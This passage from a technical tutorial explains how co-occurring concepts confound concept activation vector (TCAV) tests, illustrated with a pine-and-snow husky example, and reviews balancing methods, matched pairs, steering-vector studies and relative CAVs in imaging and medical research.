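The remaining check is to keep the pine photographs, replace the negatives and see whether the score changes. The analyst first needs to know how much the score changes when one random batch replaces another. Martin measured this for "striped" and the class "zebra" in the image classifier Inception v3, using ten batches of 50 random images and ten different selections of training images. In one of the last layers, the score from the standard classifier averaged 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.28. Using the difference of means reduced the standard deviation to 0.085, and increasing each batch to 500 images reduced it to 0.042. In an earlier layer, the standard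 deviation was 0.054 with the standard classifier. With that classifier, a change of 0.2 could therefore be noise in the later layer but a clear effect in the earlier one.

The new negatives should differ in how often they show the suspected concept. Tropical beaches would leave the husky score at 1.0, because they only add to the imbalance. If the analyst uses snowy scenes without pines, the imbalance becomes −0.20, the CAV points slightly away from snow, and the score drops to 0. This drop shows that snow contributes to the score, but not that pines contribute nothing. The score would still drop to 0 if pines raised the husky output a tenth as much as snow does, but it would stay at 1.0 if they raised it half as much. Recording the average directional derivative also helps, because it can change while the score stays at 0 or 1.

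A test can be confounded even if its score stays the same when the negatives change. In the skin-lesion experiment, the scores for the clinical concepts were similar with random and "absent" negatives, but Nicolson and colleagues trusted neither version. Both comparisons may have been confounded in the same way. If irregular structures are a sign of melanoma, the images that show them probably include more melanomas, and more of melanoma's other signs, than either negative set does. Changing the negatives can also create new imbalances, so the analyst needs to count the other concepts again. Snowy scenes, for example, might include many skiers.

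Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, changed both example sets to look for confounding in a medical network. The network detects atrial fibrillation, an abnormal heart rhythm, in ten-second windows of electrocardiogram recordings. Irregular heartbeat timing is more common during fibrillation, so a CAV for irregular timing might detect fibrillation instead. They rebuilt their CAVs using only windows without fibrillation. Of nine results (three concepts in three layers), one changed direction, one became significant and one stopped being significant.

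The design is too weak to show that these changes corrected anything:

- Nobody knows how much the network really relies on each concept, so there is no way to tell which version of a score is right. Jennah and colleagues acknowledge this.
- Removing the fibrillation windows also changes which patients and heart rhythms supply the examples, and the study doesn't control for this.
- Each significance test rests on 200 trials that resample windows from the same 84 recordings. These trials are not independent evidence, and with so many of them even a tiny difference can become significant.
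- The paper classifies one result as replicating across five separately trained networks, although it was not significant in the reference network and so fails the paper's own criterion.

The study is therefore poor evidence about how common confounding is or whether this control reduces it.

### Why the significance test misses the error

The standard significance test also changes the negatives, but it draws each batch at random, so every batch contains about the same amount of snow. The snow component of the difference-of-means CAV therefore stays near 0.70, with a standard deviation of about 0.04 across batches. It would have to fall by 16 standard deviations to reach zero, so all 500 runs give a score of 1.0.

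A confounded CAV passes a significance test because its scores are consistent from run to run. Comparing them with the scores from random CAVs doesn't help, since scores of 1.0 still differ clearly from the random ones. The permutation test by Pfau and colleagues guards more strictly against chance results, but shuffling the concept labels breaks the link with snow as well as the link with pines. A significant result in any of these tests means that the pine photographs differ from random ones in some way that affects the husky output, but it doesn't show that the pines are the difference.

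### Accidents in the positive set

The positive photographs are a sample too, and every retraining repeats their accidents, such as an unusual amount of snow. Wenkmann and Garreau leave these accidents out when they calculate how much CAVs vary. They treat the positive images as fixed, so these add no variance at all. That is the right assumption for predicting how much results differ between users who share the same positive images. To know how well the CAV represents pine trees in general, we also have to count the variance from sampling the positives:

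$$\text{total variance} = \frac{T_+}{n} + \frac{T_-}{N}$$

Here $n$ and $N$ are the numbers of positive and negative images, and $T_+$ and $T_-$ are the variances of the activations within each group, summed over all activations. Rerunning the test with new negatives measures only the second term. Suppose $T_+$ and $T_-$ are equal and there are 50 positive images. Increasing the negatives from 50 to 1,000 makes the variance between runs 20 times smaller but reduces the total variance only by about half, so the CAV looks far more stable than it is.

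Martin varied the positive images and found that the choice of negatives affected the score much more. But the comparison was uneven, because each new negative set contained 50 different images, while each new positive set took 34 images from the same 50. Any two positive sets therefore shared about 23 images. In a harsher test, Martin removed 30 of the 34 positive training images at random and computed the CAV from the remaining four. With the difference of means or logistic regression, the scores stayed within a fairly narrow range. The CAVs for "grassland" changed more than those for "striped", probably because photographs of grassland are more varied.

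This is encouraging for simple textures, but a small subset of a biased collection usually has the same bias. If 80% of the pine photographs show snow, about 80% of a random subset will too. Resampling the positives can therefore show how much the score depends on a few particular images, but not whether a theme runs through the whole collection. To check for such a theme, the analyst needs pine photographs from a different source, such as pictures taken in summer. If the husky score falls from 1.0 to around 0.5 with the new photographs, something other than pines probably produced the original result, and comparing the two collections may show what it was.

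## Balancing other concepts across the positive and negative examples

Once the analyst knows that snow is far more common in her pine photographs than in the random ones, she can balance the two sets by choosing, weighting or editing examples so that snow is equally frequent in both. The CAV then no longer gets a snow component from the imbalance, though any entanglement in the network itself remains.

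### Which concepts to balance

The analyst should balance concepts that accompany the target but are not part of it. For example, snow accompanies pines in her photographs, but a tree can be a pine without snow, so she should balance snow. She should not balance a concept that is part of the target, because doing so removes some of the influence she wants to measure.

Suppose an analyst tests the concept "black and white stripes" on a network that scores "zebra" only by the contrast between black and white areas. The stripes consist of that contrast, arranged in parallel bands. If she balances the contrast by using chessboards and piano keys as negatives, the two sets differ only in arrangement. The network ignores arrangement, so the score varies around 0.5 and stripes appear not to matter, even though painting them on a white horse would raise the zebra output.

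A useful way to decide what belongs to the target is to imagine adding only the target to a picture and consider what must come with it. Adding a pine means adding needles and a trunk, but not snow. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) applies the same rule to computer-drawn shapes. The two images in a pair match in every visual feature, such as the total area the shapes cover, except those that change as a direct consequence of changing the target.

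Whether to balance a co-occurring concept sometimes depends on the question. Nicolson and colleagues point out that sky and blue are inherently linked, so it makes little sense to treat them as independent. An analyst who wants to know whether the sky matters, colour included, should not balance the examples for blue. Testing whether the network recognises sky apart from its colour requires grey skies and sunsets among the positives, and blue walls and blue water among the negatives.

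*How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, 2018) makes the same point about brain scans. A researcher trying to recognise schizophrenia from scans may treat substance abuse as a confound, while one studying substance abuse may treat schizophrenia as a confound. The analyst should therefore choose which concepts to balance before she sees any scores. Otherwise she could keep changing the list until the result suits her.

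### Discarding images

The simplest procedure is to drop photographs until snow is equally common in both sets. For sets of equal size, each must contain the same number of snowy photographs and the same number without snow. The random set has only 10 snowy photographs, and the pine set has only 20 without snow, so the largest possible size is

$$\min(80, 10) + \min(20, 90) = 10 + 20 = 30$$

Each set then has 30 photographs, a third of them with snow, and 60 of the original 200 survive. All 140 discarded photographs fit the pattern, since they are either snowy pines or random scenes without snow. In the model from the earlier sections, the difference of the means becomes

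$$v_{\text{mean}} = (1 - 0)\,u_A + \left(\tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3}\right) u_B = u_A$$

The snow term is now only noise, whose standard deviation has risen from 0.045 to 0.082 because the sets are smaller. If the rest of the network is linear, this noise makes each CAV score either 0 or 1, so only the average over freshly drawn samples, 0.5, gives the correct answer.

Each freshly drawn set must consist of new photographs. If the analyst repeatedly draws balanced sets from the same 200 photographs, every set contains the same 20 snowless pines and the same 10 snowy random scenes, so all the sets share the noise from those 30 photographs. If that noise lies one standard deviation towards snow, about 89% of the draws will score 1.

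Ten separate collections of photographs would give her ten independent scores. Eight or more of them would agree by chance about 11% of the time, so eight scores of 1 would be weak evidence that pines influence the husky output. A large enough influence would still be detectable. If pines raised the husky output a tenth as much as snow does, about 89% of the balanced CAVs would score 1, and if they raised it half as much, almost all would.

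Discarding is easy to explain and works with any way of fitting a CAV. Thirty images can also be enough to find a strong influence, such as that of arms on the class "dumbbell", which Kim and colleagues found.

The analyst can keep more photographs if she lets the sets differ in size. If she uses 22 pines, 2 of them snowy, and 99 random scenes, 9 of them snowy, then exactly one photograph in eleven shows snow in each set. Using these 121 photographs reduces the noise in the snow component to 0.075. The disadvantage is that almost all the "pine" examples are now pines without snow.

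### Weighting images

Instead of discarding photographs, the analyst can count some more heavily than others. To make snow count for a third of each set, she gives these weights:

| Photographs | Number | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| Pine with snow | 80 | 0.42 |
| Pine without snow | 20 | 3.33 |
| Random with snow | 10 | 3.33 |
| Random without snow | 90 | 0.74 |

The weighted averages contain equal amounts of snow, so the snow term cancels again. All 200 photographs contribute, but the unequal weights reduce precision. The weighted averages are as precise as unweighted averages of about 42 pine and 62 random photographs, which is still better than 30 of each.

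Discarding photographs at random many times and averaging the resulting CAVs gives this same weighted CAV. Brain-imaging researchers often repeat the discarding like this. For example, *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions* describes an analysis repeated on 100 random subsets of the trials, each balanced for both response direction and task rule. Repetition reduces the noise from the choice of subset but can't remove noise that all the subsets share.

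Weighting images may have no effect if the analyst trains a classifier. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a logistic regression for each of 148 object concepts, using 50 images with the object and 50 without. The classifier separated every training set perfectly. In that case, without a penalty on large coefficients, it tends towards the boundary with the widest margin. That boundary depends only on the positions of the nearest images, so counting an image three times doesn't move it. An analyst who uses weights should therefore compute the difference of the means or train the classifier with a strong penalty.

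Discarding examples affects this kind of classifier only on average. If closeness has nothing to do with snow, the probability that the nearest pine photograph is snowy and the nearest random one is not falls from 0.72 in the original sets to 1/3 × 2/3, or 0.22, in the balanced sets. The opposite arrangement is then just as likely. A single classifier can still tilt towards snow or away from it, with equal probability.

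### Collecting every combination

The analyst could also go back to the image search and collect 50 photographs of each combination: pines with snow, pines without snow, snow without pines, and neither. The positive and negative sets would then have 100 photographs each, half of them showing snow, and she wouldn't have to discard any.

She can also use the same 200 photographs to compute a CAV for snow that pines do not confound. She can compute the pine CAV separately from the snowy photographs and from the snowless ones. If the two pine CAVs differ by more than noise would explain, the network represents pines differently in snow. Discarding or weighting examples is unlikely to reveal this difference when there are so few exceptions.

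Experimenters who draw their own images can easily balance the other concepts across the positive and negative examples, as Nicolson and colleagues did in the unaltered version of Elements. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* describes sampling 1,000 sets of background properties and drawing each set with every combination of shape, stroke and layout.

The number of combinations doubles with each additional yes-or-no concept. The target and five other concepts make 64 combinations, so ten photographs of each would come to 640. Some combinations will be hard to find, and photographs of them tend to be unusual in other ways. Photographs of pines on a tropical beach, for instance, may come mostly from holiday advertisements.

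### Matched pairs

A matched pair consists of two inputs that differ only in the target, such as the same snowy slope with and without a pine. The CAV is the average difference over $n$ pairs:

$$v_{\text{pair}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f_l(x_i^+) - f_l(x_i^-)\right]$$

Here $x_i^+$ is the image with the target and $x_i^-$ is its partner. Any concept the partners share is equally frequent in both sets, even if nobody has labeled it. This is the main advantage of pairs over the other procedures, which balance only the concepts that the analyst has counted. Pairs can also reduce noise. The table compares the procedures in the husky model and assumes that partners share 95% of their noise variance.

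| Example sets | Images | Snow component | Noise in snow component |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs, unweighted | 200 | 0.70 | 0.045 |
| Discarding, equal sets | 60 | 0 | 0.082 |
| Discarding, unequal sets | 121 | 0 | 0.075 |
| All photographs, weighted | 200 | 0 | 0.063 |
| 50 of each combination | 200 | 0 | 0.045 |
| 30 matched pairs | 60 | 0 | 0.018 |

Less noise makes a small real influence easier to detect, but it doesn't bring an individual score closer to 0.5 when pines have no influence.

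Photographs rarely come in pairs that are identical except for one concept, so researchers often make them. No existing collection of traffic scenes had such pairs, so *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) produced them with CARLA, a driving simulator. Image-editing networks can work from real photographs, but they may have learned the association the analyst wants to remove. For example, an editor trained on photographs of pines in snow could add snow along with each pine. *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (2022) addresses this by using two pre-trained networks to help train an image generator, so that one feature changes while the other stays the same. The analyst should still inspect the edited pairs. If she edits only the positive images, any trace the software leaves becomes another co-occurring concept.

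She could instead match existing photographs by their activations. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) uses this method because a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3, for example, almost always also differ in style and stroke width. An algorithm pairs the images one to one to minimize the total distance between partners. The method assumes that images with similar activations are also similar in everything except the target.

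One-to-one matching by itself does not balance the sets. If every image has a partner, the average of the paired differences equals the difference between the two averages, whichever partners the algorithm chooses. The husky analyst would get a snow component of 0.7 no matter how she matched her 100 pines to her 100 random photographs. To reduce it, she would have to drop the poor matches or use some negatives more than once.

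*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) takes the second route and pairs each positive activation with the nearest negative one, and the same negative may be used in several pairs. If snow determined which photographs were nearest, the 80 snowy pines would all be paired with the 10 snowy random scenes. This would balance snow, but the negative set would provide only as much precision as about 15 equally weighted photographs. The nearest negatives may also be the ones that most resemble pines, such as photographs of other conifers, which would weaken the pine direction.

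### Paired texts for language models

Matched pairs are much easier to write than to photograph. A language model also turns its input into activations, one set for each token (a word or part of a word). Researchers often compute a steering vector from these activations and add it to them to change what the model writes. The simplest steering vector is the same difference of means as a CAV. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), most steering methods learn from paired samples, one showing a behaviour and the other its opposite or absence.

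The most closely matched pairs differ in a single word. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses a language model to generate 100 subjects for each concept and puts each subject into a template twice, as in "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". Every subject appears in both sets, so no profession can be more common among the happy sentences than the sad ones. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses about 50 pairs per behaviour, and the two versions of each prompt share a template.

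Looser pairs also differ in other concepts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* gives an example of free-form text where a happy speaker mentions sunshine and an unhappy one mentions rain. If most pairs did this, the direction for mood would partly represent the weather. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), one pair for formality contrasts writing a professional email about quarterly performance with texting a friend about the quarter. The two prompts differ in medium and audience as well as tone. Such differences cancel only if they point in different directions from pair to pair, but formal prompts will usually involve email more often than texting.

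Length is easy to overlook when balancing examples. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) describes training a classifier on pairs of word lists and removing any pair whose lists differ by more than two tokens, since the classifier could otherwise use length instead of meaning. Of 500 pairs, about 130 remain after this and the other filters, so filtering can remove about three quarters of the examples even when the text is generated.

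A model's own answers can also unbalance a pair of examples. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that describe the model as honest or dishonest and then ask the same question. At the end of the question, the model's representations of the two prompts are about 95% the same. If the model then answered, it might name Paris for one prompt and Berlin for the other, and the vector could encode the difference between the cities. The method therefore takes activations before the model answers.

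Two sentences that differ by one word can still differ in several concepts inside the model. A model that has learned to associate "old" with "male" may represent an old engineer as more male than a young one, although neither sentence mentions gender. Balancing the texts does not remove this entanglement. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) describes building pairs that change only one concept as inherently difficult and accepts that real pairs may not meet this standard.

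### When balancing fails

If every pine photograph shows snow, the analyst can't give the two sets the same mixture of snowy and snowless scenes. She can only compare snowy scenes with and without pines, and the random set contains just 10 snowy photographs without pines. The result would then apply only to snowy scenes. Having a few snowless pine photographs would hardly help. If there were 2 among 100, weighting the set so that snowy scenes made up a third of the total would give those 2 photographs the other two thirds, and the set would be as precise as 4 or 5 equally weighted photographs.

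Balancing many concepts by discarding photographs quickly leaves few to work with. If a second concept were as unbalanced as snow and occurred independently of it within each set, about 23 photographs per set would remain instead of 30. With three such concepts about 13 would remain, and with four about 8. The analyst can keep more by matching only how often each concept occurs, not how often each combination does. That is enough for a difference of means only if the layer adds the concepts together, rather than representing a snowy mountain as something more than snow plus a mountain.

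Concepts without labels are harder to deal with because balancing one concept can unbalance another. Suppose 15 photographs in each set show green grass and no snow, so grass starts out balanced. When discarding photographs, the analyst keeps all 15 grassy pines because she needs every pine without snow, but she keeps only about 3 of the grassy random scenes. Grass now appears in 50% of the pine photographs and 11% of the random ones. She would notice this in a second count only if grass was on her list.

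*Probing the Probes* indicates how much unlabelled content a CAV can pick up. For each of 148 concepts, such as "horse", Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained an ordinary CAV on equal numbers of images with and without the object. They then trained a second CAV, using as positive examples images without horses that the first had mistaken for horses. The second CAVs, whose training images never showed the target object, classified new images of the concepts with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the first. The two CAVs for each concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62.

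Some of that similarity is expected, because the first CAV was used to select the positive images for the second. The accuracy is stronger evidence, since it was measured on new images. Horse photographs evidently have much in common besides horses, and using equal numbers of positive and negative examples does not balance these other shared features.

A yes-or-no label can also hide differences in strength. If the snowy pines stand in deep snow and the snowy random scenes have only a dusting, worth 0.4 on the same scale, the balanced sets still produce a snow component of

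$$\tfrac{1}{3}\,(1 - 0.4) = 0.2$$

This is more than twice the noise, so about 99% of the CAVs would score 1. The analyst could avoid it by recording how much of each picture the snow covers and matching the positive and negative examples on that amount instead.

A concept's position in the image also matters. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise classes such as "striped triangles on the left". CAVs scored high for this class when their examples had stripes on the left, but often gave no significant result when the stripes were on the right. So if snow covers the ground in the pine photographs but only distant peaks in the random ones, the CAV may point towards snow at the bottom of the picture and away from snow at the top. Most huskies stand on the ground, so the score could be high even though both sets contain the same amount of snow. Flipping photographs sideways balances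 left and right, but not top and bottom.

Discarding examples also changes what kind of pine the CAV represents. Balancing raises the share of snowless pines among the positives from a fifth to two thirds. If most of them are close-ups from a gardening catalogue, the analyst is now mainly testing the importance of close-ups of pines.

### What discarding did to a study of brain scans

Snoek and colleagues tested what discarding does to a classifier. They trained classifiers to tell women from men in brain scans of 217 people, using maps of either grey or white matter. Brain size was the confound because men's brains are larger on average. Size alone identified gender fairly well, with F1 scores of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance. (The F1 score is a measure of accuracy that allows for unequal group sizes.)

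They discarded people until brain size and gender were no longer significantly correlated, which removed 46.1% of the people from the grey-matter data and 39.6% from the white-matter data. The classifiers' performance often rose, especially for grey matter. They had expected it to fall, because discarding people removed both a useful clue and much of the data.

Their explanation is that discarding tends to remove people who are hard to classify. They illustrated this with simulated data for 1,000 people, each with a single measured feature. Accuracy rose from 0.589 to 0.801 after discarding. A classifier trained on the people who remained misclassified 20% of them, but 75% of those removed. They chose this dataset from 1,000 simulated ones because it had the largest rise in accuracy, so it shows how the problem arises, not how large it usually is. In the real scans, the classifiers also did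 worse on the people who had been removed.

The same thing could happen with pines. Suppose snow hides some of the needles, so that a snowy pine has a pine coordinate of 0.6 and a snowless one has 1. Discarding 70 snowy pines raises the average coordinate from 0.68 to 0.87. The classifier becomes more accurate because the hardest photographs are gone, even though it is no better at recognising pines.

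Snoek and colleagues conclude that removing people from the sample is not an appropriate way to control for confounds, and recommend a form of statistical adjustment instead. They give good evidence that the accuracy is misleading, but their comparison with the removed people is not entirely fair, because the classifiers were trained only on the people who remained and would probably have done worse on any group that differed from them. The preprint extends the criticism to balancing before the data are collected, while the abstract of the journal version (2019) mentions only balancing afterwards.

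The result doesn't transfer directly to concept testing, because a TCAV score depends on the direction of the CAV and not on the classifier's accuracy. In another simulation from the same study, discarding examples didn't create a false effect, since performance stayed at chance when the feature carried almost no real information. Brain size is also continuous, so discarding can balance it only approximately. Snoek and colleagues note that categories can be balanced exactly, so the husky analyst can use equal numbers of snowy photographs in both sets. She still should not take a rise in the classifier's accuracy as evidence that the balanced CAV is better, and she should also test the classifier on the photographs she discarded.

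### Direct comparisons of balanced and unbalanced examples

Few experiments compare balanced with unbalanced examples while keeping the network fixed. The red-triangle experiment changed both the examples and the network. The negation experiment by Kumar and colleagues comes closer. The damage to the task classifier from repeatedly removing "negation" directions depended on whether the data used to find those directions were balanced. This is good evidence that balance matters for such directions, but the experiment did not measure a TCAV score.

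*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives a more recent example, using steering vectors for an image generator's text encoder. When the prompts for age contrasted young women with old men, moving along the age direction also changed the gender of the person in the image. The paper addresses this by generating balanced pairs and using only the tokens relevant to the concept. Because it combines these two changes, it doesn't show how much balancing alone contributed.

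If the husky analyst's score changes after balancing, the reason might be that the sets shrank from 100 photographs to 30. She can test this by also drawing sets of 30 that keep the original shares of snow, with 24 snowy photographs in the pine set and 3 in the random set. In the husky model, these small unbalanced sets would still give a score of 1.0 nearly every time. If the score varied around 0.5 only with the balanced sets, their smaller size could not be the reason.

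## Building and reading a relative CAV

The husky analyst can use another concept, such as birch trees, as the negative set instead of random photographs. She then tests whether the husky output rises as the activations move from birches towards pines. This direction is called a relative CAV, and the score it gives is a relative TCAV score. If the birch photographs show snow as often as the pine photographs do, snow cancels out of the direction, and she doesn't have to discard or weight any photographs. However, the score only shows whether pines raise the husky output more than birches do, not whether pines matter to the network.

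### Two ways to build one

Kim and colleagues introduced relative CAVs in the same paper as TCAV and described two constructions. In the simpler one, the analyst trains the linear classifier to separate images of the target concept $C$ from images of a comparison concept $D$. The vector points from $D$ towards $C$, and another image's position along it shows whether that image is closer to $C$ or to $D$. An image near the middle may show both concepts or neither. If $C$ is pines and $D$ is birches, for example, a mixed forest could have the same position as an empty beach.

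The other construction combines several concepts in the negative set. Given images of stripes, dots and mesh, the analyst trains the CAV for each pattern against the images of the other two combined.

These CAVs have a simple form if the analyst uses the difference of means and the sets are equally large. Let $K$ be the number of concepts, $\mu_k$ the average activations for concept $k$, and $\bar\mu$ the average of all $K$ of these. Then

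$$v_k = \mu_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq k}\mu_j = \frac{K}{K-1}\,(\mu_k - \bar\mu)$$

Each CAV shows how a concept deviates from the average of its group, and the $K$ vectors add up to zero.

An analyst can build a relative CAV without intending to. In Elements, for example, the random images are a mixture of a few colours, so a CAV for red against random images points in about the same direction as a CAV for red against the other colours.

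### From fine comparisons to a control for confounding

Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs to compare related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, whose ordinary CAVs have much in common. Comparing the concepts directly removes what they share and leaves the difference. Kim and colleagues do not present relative CAVs as a way to deal with confounding.

Some later papers use relative CAVs for other reasons. *Concept Activation Vectors for Generating User-Defined 3D Shapes* (2022) notes that the CAV for one group of shapes, such as sporty cars, can change when another concept replaces the random shapes, and treats this as a way to get more targeted directions. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) uses only relative vectors, because a flat boundary is more likely to separate two distinct concepts than one concept from everything else. *ConEx* (2026), a method for showing which parts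 of an image matter, takes the negatives for each concept from images of the other concepts and subtracts the averages.

In the clearest use of a relative CAV as a control, *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records* (Mincu, Baur and colleagues, 2020) compared patients who had taken a certain kind of drug with similar patients who had not, choosing both groups from patients who later developed the same condition. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) applies similar reasoning to CAVs for a confounder. All the examples usually have to come from one class, or the CAV will mix the confounder with the features that define the class. To get a CAV for snow, the husky analyst would compare huskies in snow with huskies elsewhere. If she compared them with other dogs on grass, the CAV would also contain whatever distinguishes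 huskies from other dogs.

### When the co-occurring concept cancels

In the husky model, suppose that the layer also represents the comparison concept along its own direction $u_D$, perpendicular to the others. The difference of the means is then

$$v_{C,D} = u_C - u_D + \delta\,u_B$$

where $u_C$ is the direction for pines, $u_B$ the direction for snow, and $\delta$ the imbalance. Snow cancels only if it is equally common in both sets. Whether it does depends entirely on which photographs of $D$ the analyst uses:

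| Negative set | Share with snow | Difference of means | Snow component, discriminant | Score for "pine tree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random photographs | 10% | $u_C + 0.7\,u_B$ | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| Palms without snow | 0% | $u_C - u_{\text{palm}} + 0.8\,u_B$ | 0.44 | 1.0 |
| Winter birches | 80% | $u_C - u_{\text{birch}}$ | 0 | 0 or 1, by chance |
| Palms and winter birches, half each | 40% | $u_C - 0.5\,u_{\text{palm}} - 0.5\,u_{\text{birch}} + 0.4\,u_B$ | 0.16 | 1.0 |

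The network responds only to snow, so the correct score should vary around 0.5 from one fresh pair of sets to the next. Only the winter birches give this result. Palms are worse than random photographs, because a few of the random photographs show snow. Training a discriminant doesn't help, since its snow component rises from 0.31 to 0.44. Mixing palms with birches halves the imbalance but leaves the score at 1.0. So a relative CAV, like one built with random negatives, controls for snow only when the analyst has balanced the snow between the two sets. An analyst who picks palms because they are "also trees", without counting the snow, makes the confounding worse.

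The comparison with winter birches works because both kinds of photograph have the same fault. Against the same random photographs, the ordinary CAVs for pines and for birches would each contain a snow component of 0.7. With the difference of means, the relative CAV is the first of these vectors minus the second:

$$(\mu_C - \mu_N) - (\mu_D - \mu_N) = \mu_C - \mu_D$$

Here $\mu_N$ is the average of the random photographs, and it cancels along with the snow. The analyst could therefore get the same derivative by subtracting one ordinary derivative from the other, if she didn't scale the CAVs.

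A relative CAV can also cancel entanglement, which balancing can't do. In the earlier example of overlapping directions, adding a pine moved the activations 0.6 along the snow direction even when the examples were balanced. If adding a birch also moves them 0.6, the difference between the two has no component along snow. With palms, which the network may associate with beaches, the overlap might be −0.2, leaving a difference of 0.8 along snow. But if the husky output increases along the snow direction, adding either a pine or a birch raises it. The relative score for pines against birches would still fall on either side of 0.5 by chance. A reader could correctly conclude from it that pines matter no more than birches, but couldn't tell that both matter.

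The skin-lesion experiment by Nicolson and colleagues shows where a relative CAV is useful. In the simple model of that experiment, the CAVs for regular and irregular blood vessels were $p + r$ and $p - r$, where $p$ is the presence of vessels and $r$ is their regularity. Comparing irregular vessels directly with regular ones would give $-2r$, which removes presence and leaves irregularity. The relative CAV would also include any other sign of melanoma that is more common in lesions with irregular vessels, so the analyst would still need to balance those signs.

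### More than the comparison concept is not the same as important

Suppose that the rest of the network is linear, and let $e_C$, $e_D$ and $e_B$ be the changes in the class output when an image gains the target, comparison or co-occurring concept. Before scaling, the derivative along the relative CAV is

$$e_C - e_D + \delta\,e_B$$

Even with $\delta = 0$, a positive result can have two causes. If pines have no effect and birches lower the husky output by 0.5, the derivative is +0.5 and "pine tree" scores 1.0. If pines raise the output by 0.5 and birches have no effect, the derivative and score are again +0.5 and 1.0. The score can also be 0 when pines do raise the output. If pines raise it by 0.3 and birches by 0.5, "pine tree" scores 0, and the analyst might conclude that pines lower the husky output. "Pine tree" would score 1.0 if the same pines were compared with larches that raise the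 output by 0.1.

Swapping the two sets only reverses the vector. The scores for $C$ against $D$ and for $D$ against $C$ therefore add up to 1, provided no image has a derivative of exactly zero. For example, if pines score high against birches, birches must score low against pines, so the second score adds no information.

The union construction has a similar constraint. Its $K$ vectors add up to zero, and so do the $K$ derivatives for each class image. Unless the derivatives are all zero, at least one is positive and at least one is negative, so the $K$ scores must add up to between 1 and $K-1$. With three textures, at least one must score 0.33 or more, even if the network's response to all three is only noise. The three also can't all score 1.0, even if they all strongly raise the output. The rule is exact for differences of means with sets of equal size and only approximate for trained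 classifiers.

Pairwise scores can also form a cycle when the order of the concepts varies from image to image. Suppose the network responds most to pines, then birches, then larches on a third of the husky photographs. On another third the order is birches, larches, pines, and on the rest it is larches, pines, birches. Pines then score 0.67 against birches, birches score 0.67 against larches, and larches score 0.67 against pines. Each comparison seems to have a winner, but no tree is the most important overall. The average derivatives can't form a cycle, because each concept has a single number and the comparisons are differences between those numbers, so the analyst should record them as well.

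Yeh and colleagues also describe relative CAVs as most useful for finding which of several concepts is most relevant, rather than whether a concept is relevant at all. Even a large derivative doesn't establish that a concept is relevant. *Best of both worlds* (2021) points out that it shows only that the gradient is well aligned with the CAV, not how much the direction contributed to the model's decision.

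### Zebras, dumbbells and diseased retinas

Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs for many of their main results. For the class "zebra", they compared striped, dotted and zigzagged textures. Among the CAVs that passed their significance test, "striped" was consistently the most important. The comparison is well chosen for this purpose because texture images often show a pattern that fills the whole frame, the property that distorted Martin's CAV for "striped". If the dotted and zigzagged patterns also fill the frame, this property cancels out, even though an analyst who counted only objects would have missed it.

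Other differences between the texture sets remain. If more striped images than dotted ones are black and white, the CAV for stripes will also point towards black-and-white contrast, and stripes will get a high score in a network that uses this contrast to recognise zebras. Kim and colleagues do not report how often such properties appear in each set.

One test for the class "dumbbell" compared pictures of arms with pictures of other concepts and found that arms mattered most. The comparison gives less protection here, because an image search for arms may return people lifting weights. If half of the arm pictures showed a dumbbell and none of the others did, the imbalance would be 0.5, and arms would score high even in a network that ignored them and responded only to the dumbbells. The relative comparison doesn't rule out this confound. The conclusion may still well be right, because evidence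 that doesn't depend on these pictures supports it. Earlier researchers had produced a picture of a dumbbell with DeepDream, which alters an image to make a chosen part of the network respond strongly, and the picture included an arm holding the dumbbell.

A relative comparison can hide the effect of a feature that all the example sets share. In their appendix, Kim and colleagues compare bolo ties, Windsor ties and bow ties for the class "suit". The scores can show which kind of tie raises the output for "suit" most, but not whether wearing a tie matters, because every picture in all three sets should contain one.

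In the medical example, Kim and colleagues tested a network that predicts the grade of diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from photographs of the eye. Doctors grade the disease from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For grade 4, the signs that doctors use for that grade scored high and an unrelated sign scored low. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm that indicates a higher grade also scored fairly high, contrary to the doctors' rules. This matched the network's errors, since it often predicted grade 2 for grade 1 eyes. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight for grade 1.

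That agreement makes the result more credible, but confounding is still possible. Eyes with signs of a higher grade probably often have the milder signs as well. If the photographs of the higher-grade aneurysms also contain many of the small aneurysms typical of grade 1, the CAV for the higher-grade aneurysms may point partly towards the small ones. The union construction reduces this problem if the small aneurysms are among the negatives. For example, if 90% of the positives and 40% of the negatives show them, the imbalance is 0.5 instead of 0.9. But this reduction depends on the mixture of images and may not be enough to change the score. The method also creates part of the contrast between high and low scores, since the scores in a union comparison can't all be high.

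In all four examples, relative CAVs rank related concepts, as intended. None of the examples varies how often another concept appears in the sets, so none tests whether the comparison removes confounding.

### A relative concept in hospital records

Mincu and colleagues studied a network that reads the records of intensive-care patients hour by hour and predicts whether they will develop a kidney injury within 48 hours. One of their concepts was treatment with NSAIDs, a group of painkillers that can damage the kidneys. The positive examples were patients with normal kidney function who received an NSAID and then developed a kidney injury. The negative examples were patients who also started with normal function and developed an injury, but had not received an NSAID beforehand.

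Without this restriction, kidney injury might have been more common among patients who received NSAIDs, and the CAV could have pointed towards injury itself. Mincu and colleagues give this as a reason to control for the outcome. They also used groups of equal size and chose negatives that resembled the positives in age, sex, length of stay, time from admission to injury, and whether the patient died in hospital.

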